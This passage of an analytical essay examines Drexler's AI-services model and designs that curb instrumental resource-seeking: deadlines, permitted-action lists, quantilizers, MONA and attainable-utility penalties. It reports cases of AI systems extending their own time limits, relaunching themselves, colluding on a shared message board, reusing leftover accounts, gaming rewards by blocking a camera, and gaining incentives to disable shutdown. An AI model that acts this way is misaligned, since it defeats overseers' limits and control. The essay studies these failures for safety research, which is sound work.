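He expects no drive to expand mainly because a system with a bounded task has no use for the gains, which is the ends hypothesis applied to services. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it receives, and a more intelligent version would have no larger goal. Any effort it put into staying in operation next year would be wasted.

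Drexler also argues that strong optimization makes a system more specialized. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers because its designers left out everything that would slow it down. Similarly, he expects a translation system optimized for both quality and cost to be unable to plan a vehicle's route. During development, developers can also penalize computation more heavily than its actual cost would justify, so that the system has little capacity for planning anything outside its task. This second argument is about means, since a system without that capacity may never represent the unofficial options.

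A service also doesn't need to improve itself, because another service has the separate task of developing better versions. Developers can restart a service from a saved copy after each task, which lets them control what it remembers.

Drexler accepts that AI services as a whole would still tend to survive and gain resources, without any of them planning to. He compares this tendency to the growth of an economy: software that people find useful stays in use, and companies that sell good services can buy more hardware. The tendency isn't an instrumental subgoal, because no system pursues it as a means to anything. But it could cause trouble if the services that survive are the ones that customers find hardest to replace.

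### What language models changed

In his report, Drexler expected specialized systems to provide specialized services. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years later, argues that the report neglected *foundation models*, which developers train on very broad data and then adapt to many uses. A single language model can translate a letter, write a program and plan a trip.

After OpenAI released GPT-4, Drexler reviewed his own report and concluded that its general picture still fit well. Companies adapt general models to particular tasks with further training and instructions, so a general technology can still deliver focused services. But he conceded that, judging by language models, general agents may be easier to build than he had thought, and he now considers it likely that people will build them. He also conceded that a language model can play the part of an agent with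 a small, bounded goal or propose plans for world conquest, depending on the prompt.

These concessions weaken his argument from optimization. A language model that writes a ward's roster has been trained on far more than rosters. Developers could train a smaller model for the roster alone, but a general model is often more convenient. The argument from bounded tasks is less affected, because it depends on what a system could gain from extra resources before its task ends, however broad its training.

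### When extra resources are worth the time

In an online discussion of Drexler's model, Richard Ngo asked whether a service would seize more resources if it realized that they would help with its bounded goal. If it would, it seems unsafe, and if it wouldn't, it isn't pursuing its goal rationally. Shah answered that it would, but he hoped there would be no way to seize a lot of resources and use them well before time ran out. In his summary, he likewise rules out the usual instrumental subgoals only if they don't help before the service reaches its limit.

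A simple model shows when they help. Suppose a task takes *W* hours on the agent's own computer. The agent can first spend *s* hours getting more hardware, which then lets it work *k* times as fast. With the hardware it needs *s* + *W*/*k* hours in total, and without it *W* hours. Getting the hardware saves time only if

*W* > *s* × *k*/(*k* − 1)

If getting the hardware takes 10 hours and doubles the agent's speed, it saves time only on tasks that would otherwise take more than 20 hours. A 15-hour task would take 17.5 hours with the hardware, so the agent would finish sooner by starting work at once. A 100-hour task would take 60 hours with the hardware.

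| Speed after spending 10 hours on hardware | Shortest task for which it breaks even |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 110 hours |
| 1.5 times as fast | 30 hours |
| Twice as fast | 20 hours |
| 5 times as fast | 12.5 hours |
| 10 times as fast | 11.1 hours |

Extra speed can't bring the threshold below 10 hours, because the agent takes that long to get the hardware. This supports Drexler's view of small tasks. But the threshold depends on how quickly the agent can get hardware as well as on the task. If renting a server takes six minutes and doubles the agent's speed, the threshold falls from 20 hours to 12 minutes.

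### How a deadline can create an incentive

Saving time matters only if the agent has a reason to finish sooner. Suppose instead that finishing the 100-hour task is worth 1 to the agent no matter when it finishes, and that it has a mild aversion to taking hardware, so doing so subtracts 0.2.

| Deadline | Value of working without extra hardware | Value of getting the hardware first | Better choice |
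|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.8 | Leave the hardware alone |
| 80 hours | 0 | 0.8 | Get the hardware |
| 60 hours | 0 | 0.8 | Get the hardware |
| 50 hours | 0 | −0.2 | Leave the hardware alone |

Without a deadline, the agent leaves the hardware alone. With a 60-hour deadline, it can finish on time only by getting the hardware, and then it takes exactly 60 hours. The deadline therefore creates the incentive it was meant to remove, much as blocking the official route made shortcuts more common in *Instrumental Choices*. A 50-hour deadline removes the incentive, because the agent couldn't finish on time even with the hardware. But a customer would gain nothing from that limit unless part of the work was useful.

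If partial work counts, we compare how much work the agent can do by the deadline with and without the extra hardware. In *D* hours it can do *D* hours' worth on its own computer, or *k* × (*D* − *s*) hours' worth if it gets the hardware first. With the original figures, a 15-hour limit allows 15 hours' worth without the hardware and only 10 with it, while a 30-hour limit allows 30 without it and 40 with it.

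The two amounts are equal at 20 hours, the same threshold as before. Under any shorter limit, getting the hardware reduces what the agent can do, however large the task is. This is probably the best defense of Drexler's time limits, because developers don't have to know how much work a task needs. But they must know how quickly the agent could get more hardware and how much it would help, which is hard to estimate for an agent that may get it in ways nobody expected. They would also have to shorten the limit as agents became better at getting hardware.

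A cap on computation can create the same problem as a deadline. If a task needs 100 machine-hours and the agent has a budget of 60, it can finish only by finding 40 more beyond its budget. Drexler suggests penalizing resource use in the system's objective. Suppose the agent can double its speed by adding a second machine. It spends 10 hours on one machine getting the second, then finishes the 100-hour task in 50 hours on both, for a total of 110 machine-hours. An agent that minimizes machine-hours would never get the second machine. If the objective also penalizes delay, the agent has a reason to get it, because 10 extra machine-hours save 40 hours of delay. It would then decline the second machine only if the penalty for a machine-hour were more than four times the penalty for an hour of delay.

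This works only if the count includes every machine. If the second machine belongs to someone else and the count omits its hours, the recorded total falls from 100 machine-hours to 60, and the agent has a new reason to use that machine. The objective would then reward the behavior Drexler wants to discourage.

### A time limit in the agent's own code

All these calculations assume that the agent can't change the limit. If it can extend its deadline by editing one line, it needs only a few seconds to get as much time as it wants. The limit then offers very little protection, even if it would otherwise make outside hardware useless.

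*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes an early case involving a system of the same name, built by the company Sakana AI and researchers at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia. The system used language models to propose ideas in machine learning, write code to test them, run the experiments and write papers about the results. Its developers gave the code two hours to run. Sometimes, when an experiment took too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

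In another run, the system wrote code that relaunched itself, and the number of running processes grew until someone intervened. In a third, it saved a copy of its progress after every update and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. The developers acknowledge that they did little to isolate the system from the computer it ran on, and *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) repeats this. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a later retelling, calls this setting a controlled sandbox and the edits sneaky.

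Calling the system "sneaky" is probably too strong. According to notes quoted in an online discussion, it wrote that a run had timed out after 7,200 seconds and openly proposed either raising the limit or finding another way to handle timeouts. One participant examined the code that Sakana later released and found that a separate program, which the system apparently can't edit, enforces the time limit. The participant also found no rule against changing the limit. The published image of the edit shows the system changing timing code that resembles part of the experiment file, which it was supposed to edit. The image doesn't match the released code exactly, so an earlier version may have worked differently.

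The system wasn't very capable either. An independent evaluation, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), found that coding errors kept it from testing five of twelve ideas, and that it often cycled through faulty versions of the same code. One experiment was supposed to compare four settings but used the same one throughout. A programmer who doesn't understand why a test has a time limit may also raise the limit just to get rid of the error message.

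Extending the limit is still consistent with the means hypothesis, since the task was narrow and more time would have helped complete it. The system didn't need to value its own survival or understand why the limit existed. The other two incidents are much weaker evidence, because the extra copies filled a disk without helping the experiment, and the relaunching may have come from an ambiguous instruction about which command would run the code.

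Most later cases with a similar structure come from experiments, such as Palisade's shutdown tests and the virtual-machine task in *Instrumental Choices*. Unlike the AI Scientist, the agents in the virtual-machine task usually had explicit rules against interfering with the limit.

Developers can keep a limit out of the agent's reach by enforcing it from a different machine, with permissions the agent doesn't have. Putting the timer in a separate file isn't enough if the agent's code can stop the program that reads the file. A person who can grant extensions is also part of the limit, and an agent that writes to them may be able to influence their decision, as the language model in the roster example could influence the ward manager.

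A time limit on each run is also less effective if work survives from one run to the next. Shah points out that a trained system with external memory might carry out a planning process that its training never bounded. In AISI's tests, later agents used accounts left by an earlier one. If an agent can leave a server running, with a note about how to reach it, the next agent can use the hardware without taking ten hours to get it. Restarting each service from a saved copy doesn't prevent this unless developers also delete what the service left elsewhere.

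In a summary, Shah argues that planning processes which look for a way past their limits will usually find nothing, so training will remove them and keep processes that help with the task. A commenter objected that such limits have many loopholes and that we often can't tell what counts as one. Shah replied that a system would need practice to get good at escaping, and that its early failures would discourage further attempts. The incidents of July 2026 support the commenter's view, at least for agents that can write and run code. However, many of those agents had hacking tasks, so developers had trained or instructed them to look for loopholes, while a translation service has much less relevant practice.

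### Services that form a chain

Even if every service stays within its limits, a combination of services might act like one agent with a broad goal. Drexler warns that connected services could develop agent-like behavior that nobody intended, and says there is no clear line between agents and other systems. But he rejects the idea that a group of rational agents must behave like one rational agent. The members can compete, and people can have one service criticize what another proposes.

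In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Ngo worries most about an overseer, a service that combines other services to perform new tasks. It would need a broad understanding of the world, and perhaps episodes of unlimited length, to carry out and monitor complex plans. If the overseer had a goal, it could use all the other services to pursue that goal.

The hardware example shows how this could happen. Suppose a project needs 150 hours of work and each service may run for at most 15 hours. That is below the 20-hour threshold, so no service has a reason to get more hardware for its own part. Ten services working one after another would finish in 150 hours. But an overseer could assign one service to get the hardware, which takes 10 hours, and then have five services do the work at double speed in 75 hours, for a total of 85 hours.

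Getting the hardware is the service's assigned task, which is narrow and finished within the limit. It is an instrumental subgoal only in the overseer's plan. Limits on the individual services therefore don't prevent the group from gathering resources if the overseer plans over a longer period.

The researcher Wei Dai made a similar point in the comments on Shah's summary. He imagined asking a bounded planning service for a way to cure cancer. The service might stop on time and still produce a plan that involves deceiving or killing people. Someone in a hurry could connect the service to a program that carries out plans automatically. Shah agreed that such a plan could contain convergent subgoals but thought they would be easier to deal with, because people or other services can read a plan before anyone acts on it. Another commenter thought Drexler would consider "cure cancer" too broad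 a task and would want people to divide it up.

Shah's reply is reasonable as long as someone reads the plan. In a chain of services, "get more hardware" appears as a request from one service to another, whereas a single agent might never write it down. In a similar example from Drexler, nobody would be surprised if a system that organizes food production asked for help with delivery, but a request for help making nerve poisons to put in food should trigger a warning. A request to rent a server is much harder to judge, since many legitimate projects need one.

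Drexler also proposes having different services check each other. He argues that collusion is hard if there are many services, they have different knowledge and aims, and one honest service is enough to expose a plan. Collusion is easier among similar services that share a history, particularly when it can succeed without everyone's cooperation. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face resembles this easier case in important respects, because the agents had similar tasks, shared a message board and could go ahead without those that refused to join. The incident shows that having many agents is no protection by itself, which is consistent with Drexler's argument.

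In a later exchange, Ngo and Shah agreed that much depends on whether complex tasks can be divided into parts that people understand. Ngo doubts that they can. While writing his comments on Drexler's model, he had to keep an overall impression of it in mind and revise that impression as he went, and he doesn't see how separate services would share that work. Drexler thinks most complex tasks divide naturally, as driving does into seeing the road, predicting other drivers and steering. Both may be right about different tasks. If so, developers will be most tempted to use a single long-running agent for the tasks that are hardest to divide.

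### Demand for longer runs

Drexler expects little demand for general agents because people pay for results, such as a translated book or a designed spacecraft, and services can provide those. Ngo thinks efficiency will favor more general agents. Many services would need similar abilities, so combining them in one system may take fewer resources. People would also slow the system down by checking its work. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI system's strategy, a company may decide it doesn't need the executive and give the combined system a goal such as maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo's comments, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

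Shah was less worried about this, at least for important decisions. He expected people to treat AI advisers much as he treats a navigation app, whose directions he nearly always follows after checking that they don't lead to a closed road. Ngo answered that the AI system would then be doing the executive's job while people acted as the board of directors. A commenter on Drexler's later review argued that services may be enough for a productive economy, but that someone who wants more money would still find it very valuable to have an agent that earns it with almost no supervision.

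Recent projects show that developers are interested in handing longer pieces of work to AI systems. The AI Scientist was meant to carry a project from an idea to a reviewed paper, and its developers were still pursuing that aim in 2026. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* reports that the system lacks the judgment to tell a promising strange result from a bug or to choose the most important directions. People therefore still have a role in choosing what to study, as Drexler would expect. The highly persistent model that OpenAI used in its July 2026 experiments may be another sign of interest in longer runs.

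These examples are better evidence of what developers want to build than of what customers will pay for. They still make Drexler's prediction of weak demand look doubtful, especially for research and programming, where stopping to brief another system can waste a lot of work.

In the hardware example, a longer job also gives the agent a reason to get more hardware. An agent with a five-hour job has no use for hardware that takes ten hours to get, but on a 40-hour job, getting the hardware first cuts the total to 30 hours. The customer could divide the 40-hour job into eight five-hour services and have an employee spend an hour checking the work after each of the first seven. That would remove the incentive within each service, but it would add seven hours to the project and require the employee to understand every part. A competitor that let one agent do the whole job would finish seven hours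 sooner, even if its agent didn't get the extra hardware.

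## Designs that restrict actions or the search over them

A time limit lets an agent use any means it can find until the time runs out. Four other designs leave the agent's task unchanged but limit its means more directly. In principle, developers can make an option physically impossible, keep it out of the agent's model, stop the search from choosing it, or make it unrewarding.

| Design | How it works | Where it acts | Main cost |
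|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted-action list | The system can carry out only the actions on a list | The world, if something outside the system enforces the list | Useful actions that nobody listed |
| Quantilizer | The system picks at random from the best fraction of ordinary actions | The search | Good plans that people rarely think of |
| MONA | Training rewards each step for how useful an overseer expects it to be | The incentives | Good strategies the overseer can't recognize |
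| Attainable-utility penalty | The system loses reward for changing what it could achieve | The incentives | Helpful preparation, even if people approve of it |

None of the four designs removes options from the system's model of the world. Stockfish is limited to chess because its model contains only chess, but a language model is trained on text about servers and timers, and developers can't easily remove that knowledge.

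### Permitted actions

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper mainly about the training method in the table, also discusses restricting an agent to low-risk actions. For example, an agent managing a data center could act freely within safe operating limits, and an agent using a computer could be unable to delete files permanently. The paper describes this as sensible when people know which actions are risky and there are few ways to reach any given outcome.

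The usual objection is that a capable planner will find the nearest action that is still allowed. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains that a system probably chose the behavior its designers want to ban because that behavior scored highly on its objective. Very similar behavior will often score nearly as well and may be just as dangerous.

In the four-state model at γ = 0.9, writing the report right away is worth 0.6 and getting a server first is worth 0.81. Suppose there are 20 ways to get extra computing power, worth between 0.75 and 0.81. If the designers ban the best 19, the agent loses at most 0.06 and still gets computing power the last way, because 0.75 is more than 0.6. But if the agent can only edit and submit the report, all 20 ways are ruled out, including any the designers never thought of.

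The objection is therefore much stronger against lists of banned actions than against lists of permitted ones. It also applies only where there are too many similar options to check, which is not the case in tic-tac-toe.

A permitted-action list has the same weakness if its entries are broad. The entry "Send a message to the ward manager" covers every text the roster-writing model could compose. The designers could replace it with a form with a few fixed fields, but the model could then no longer report a problem that the form doesn't cover. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that such lists can work for general-purpose systems, because there are usually very many ways to do something in the real world.

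Giving the list as an instruction is also not enough, because a rule in the prompt leaves the forbidden action possible. In *Instrumental Choices*, most of the shortcuts broke such rules.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the *quantilizer*, a design that doesn't need a list of dangerous actions. It starts with a probability distribution over ordinary actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction *q*. As MIRI explains, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 picks from the top 10 percent. With *q* = 1 it imitates ordinary behavior, and as *q* approaches zero it comes close to choosing the best action in the distribution.

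Let D(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in ordinary behavior and Q(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. Actions below the cutoff have a Q of zero. The actions above it have a total ordinary probability of *q*, so the quantilizer divides each of their probabilities by *q* to make them add up to 1. (An action exactly at the cutoff may get less.) For every action, then,

Q(*a*) ≤ D(*a*)/*q*

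Now let c(*a*) be the harm that action *a* does, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by c(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(*a*)c(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ D(*a*)c(*a*)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm and the sum on the right is the expected harm of ordinary behavior, so the first is at most 1/*q* times the second. At *q* = 0.01, if ordinary behavior has a one in a million chance of causing some harm, the quantilizer's chance is at most 100 times that, or one in ten thousand. It reaches that limit only if all the harmful actions are in the top 1 percent, which could happen if seizing resources nearly always helps with the task. A maximizer has no such limit, because it always takes the best action, even if people almost never take it.

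The bound also applies to good plans. If people would think of a brilliant plan one time in a million, the quantilizer chooses it at most one time in ten thousand. This makes quantilizers better suited to easy tasks than to hard ones. For a routine report, many ordinary plans work, and *q* can be 0.1 or more. In Bensinger's example of brain emulation, perhaps one ordinary plan in a million would work. To succeed reliably, the quantilizer would need a *q* of about one in a million, and the bound would then allow a one-in-a-million harm to become certain.

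The bound can also fail to help when a system makes many choices. Suppose some harm requires two particular steps, and an ordinary person has an independent one in 1,000 chance of taking each, so a one in a million chance of taking both. A quantilizer that chooses the whole plan at once with *q* = 0.01 raises the probability of the harm to at most one in 10,000. If it chooses each step separately, it can raise the probability of each step to one in 10, and that of the harm to one in 100. MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to decisions with many steps, and shows that computing the resulting policy is not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimization.

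This protection depends on the ordinary behavior being safe. When the official route was blocked in *Instrumental Choices*, agents took the shortcut in 17.6 percent of runs. If developers used those agents as the source of ordinary actions, even with *q* = 0.1 the bound would exceed 100 percent and so give no protection.

The derivation also assumes that no unmeasured effect is better than neutral. Suppose half of all ordinary actions have an unmeasured benefit of 1 and the other half an unmeasured harm of 1, so ordinary behavior does no harm on average. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 might choose only the harmful half. *When to use quantilization* argues that fully general autonomous tasks could have enormous unmeasured effects in both directions. In that case, only imitation has any guarantee. It is still an open question whether quantilizers suit important tasks.

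Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers in three simulated environments where the stated reward differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a walking robot was rewarded for how far it leaned forward, but the designer wanted it to stay up and move forward. An agent trained to maximize the reward leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximizing agents in all three environments. One quantilizer, with *q* = 0.01, also did substantially better than imitation in the walking task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two environments. These results suggest that quantilizers can prevent some gaming of the reward, but give less reason to think they will be much more capable than the people they learn from. None of the tasks gave the agent a chance to acquire resources or avoid shutdown.

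### Training on an overseer's forecast

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) trains each step only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of how much the step will help. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing what the step leads to. In contrast, ordinary reinforcement learning can reinforce a step that earns no reward itself if it leads to reward later.

Under ordinary training at γ = 0.9, the report-writing agent learns to get the server, because the later reward makes that step worth 0.81. Under MONA, the overseer sets the value of that step. If the overseer thinks renting a server is sensible and gives it 0.81, the agent learns to rent one. If the overseer sees no merit in using another team's server and gives it 0, the agent learns to write the report at once, for an expected reward of 0.6. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognize that using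 another team's server is dangerous, as long as it doesn't look useful.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in a simple causal model, an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence later states or rewards, but an agent trained this way does not. It still has an incentive to make its current step look good to the overseer.

They compared the two kinds of training in three environments. The first two used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash.

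| Environment | Task | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Write tests for a program, then write a program that passes them | Trivial tests and poor programs | Lower measured reward, but better programs |
| Loans | Rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the new text | Tone of the text revealed the nationality | Decisions about as accurate as possible without the nationality |
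| Camera | Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Agent blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | Agent pushed in one box |

In the programming and loan environments, both methods used the same rewards, so the difference came from whether later rewards could influence earlier steps. In the programming environment, the agent with the lower measured reward did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

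The camera environment is the most relevant to instrumental subgoals, because blocking the camera earns no reward by itself and only helps the agent earn reward later. The researchers also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized. Longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera, although the available actions stayed the same. This supports the ends hypothesis with respect to duration, at least in a small grid world. MONA is therefore only partly a restriction on means, because it also shortens the period over which training rewards the agent. It keeps the task the same and relies on the overseer for long-term planning.

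A drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts until after the game. An overseer would probably have given it a low score. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA would lose nothing with perfect forecasts, and that it does at least as well as an expert when the forecasts are based on that expert's way of working. They still don't recommend it for current systems, because they think developers can detect and correct most failures for now.

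MONA also fails if the forecast depends on real outcomes. In one version of the loan task, the researchers scored each rewritten application by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision and checking the result. The agent again learned to convey the applicant's nationality. MONA doesn't help with bad behavior that is rewarded within a single step, either. If one step can be a long script, an agent could acquire a server and write the report in the same step, so developers have to keep steps small enough to evaluate. MONA removes only the incentive from this training, so a model might still have habits it learned elsewhere.

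### Penalties for changing what the agent could do

Alex Turner's power-seeking theorems use a measure of how well an agent could do across many goals. He also helped develop *attainable utility preservation*, which bases a penalty on a similar measure. The method gives the agent several *auxiliary goals* besides its real one. The agent doesn't pursue them, but it loses reward for any action that changes how well it could pursue them. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) justifies the penalty on the grounds that designers may have specified the wrong goal, and an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will often still be able to pursue the right goal once the designers correct their mistake.

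*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the ingredients. Let Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the most the agent could achieve for auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s*. The baseline action *a*₀ is usually to do nothing. With one common choice of scale, the agent's reward becomes

R(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)| / Σ Qᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Increases count as well as decreases, so gaining power is as costly as losing the same amount.

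Suppose the report-writing agent has two auxiliary goals, translating a document and sorting some photos. Each has a value of 0.5 if the agent does nothing or writes the report, and 0.8 if it gets the server. Getting the server changes the two values by a total of 0.6. Dividing that by the sum of the baseline values, which is 1, gives a penalty of 0.6λ. At λ = 0.4, the value of the server route falls from 0.81 to 0.57, below the 0.6 for writing the report at once. The agent therefore writes at once, without anyone having to tell it that servers are off limits.

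The choice of baseline matters most for shutdown. Suppose someone will switch the agent off before its next action unless it disables the switch now. The value of each auxiliary goal stays at 0.5 if the agent disables the switch, but drops to 0.1 if the agent is switched off.

| Baseline | Penalty for disabling the switch | Penalty for allowing shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if the agent does nothing | 0.8/0.2 × 0.4 = 1.6 | 0 |
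| The situation before the person arrived | 0 | 0.8/1 × 0.4 = 0.32 |

With the first baseline, the penalty for disabling the switch outweighs the value of the report. With the second, the penalty meant to make the agent cautious gives it a new reason to resist shutdown. The agent's model must also include the shutdown, or the model will predict the same future whether or not the agent acts.

The choice of auxiliary goals seems to matter less than one might expect. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that randomly generated goals, which carry no information about what the designers want, still produced cautious and effective behavior. In small grid worlds, the method also compared favorably with one that preserves the agent's ability to reach other states. But these worlds contain few things to value. If both auxiliary goals depend only on the agent's own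 computer, taking another team's credits may not affect either goal, and would then carry no penalty.

The penalty also doesn't distinguish between wanted and unwanted preparation. At λ = 0.4, the agent would still write at once even if the server's owner had approved and the user would gladly have waited for the better chance of success. A high enough λ would stop the agent from doing much at all, while a low one would hardly restrain it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* proposes adjusting λ during use, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This guarantee is more helpful for frequent, minor failures than for a single irreversible one.

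### Systems that only give advice

A design could go further than any of these by leaving every action to people. Holden Karnofsky, who proposed this kind of "tool AI" in 2011, used Google Maps as his example. The program works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it, whereas an agent would also drive the car.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern argues that systems confined to advice will lose to systems that act. The economic part of the argument is that people become more of a bottleneck as systems improve. Suppose a job takes nine hours of computing and one hour of human review. Dropping the review cuts the total from ten hours to nine. If the computing becomes ten times as fast, dropping the review cuts the total from 1.9 hours to 0.9, saving more than half the time.

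Gwern also argues that acting makes systems more intelligent. A system that chooses which data to learn from, which parts of a problem to study and how long to compute can get better answers with less work. An agent can always restrict itself to giving advice, so it should do at least as well as a tool if it has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful.

That last step applies to every restriction in this section, since a system with more options can always decline to use them. But it shows only that an agent can do at least as well by its own objective without the restriction. In the programming environment, the agent with ordinary training earned more measured reward but wrote worse programs. When the objective leaves out something people care about, the less restricted system may be worth less to its owner.

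Many of the actions in Gwern's argument also don't require an open choice of means. A system can decide which examples to study or how long to think by choosing from a closed list, without a command line or an internet connection. This part of the argument supports giving systems some choices, but not every choice.

The economic part is more convincing, and events so far fit it. *Aren't AIs just tools?* (If Anyone Builds It) says that AI companies are trying to build agents because users want them and because it makes business sense. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the shift to agents, but expects the economic pressure to remain.

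Advice also has consequences. Gwern points out that navigation apps change traffic patterns because so many drivers follow them. *Tools want to become agents* adds that an advisory system is itself one of its user's resources, so if the user asks for the best plan within their resources, that plan may be to let the system act.

The bottleneck argument is weaker against the other four designs, because none of them needs a person to approve each action while the system runs. People write a permitted-action list in advance, a quantilizer samples automatically, and MONA's overseer works during training. These designs mainly hurt performance on tasks that need unusual plans or extra resources. A company that wants routine reports might hardly notice the restrictions, but one that wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have a strong reason to loosen them.
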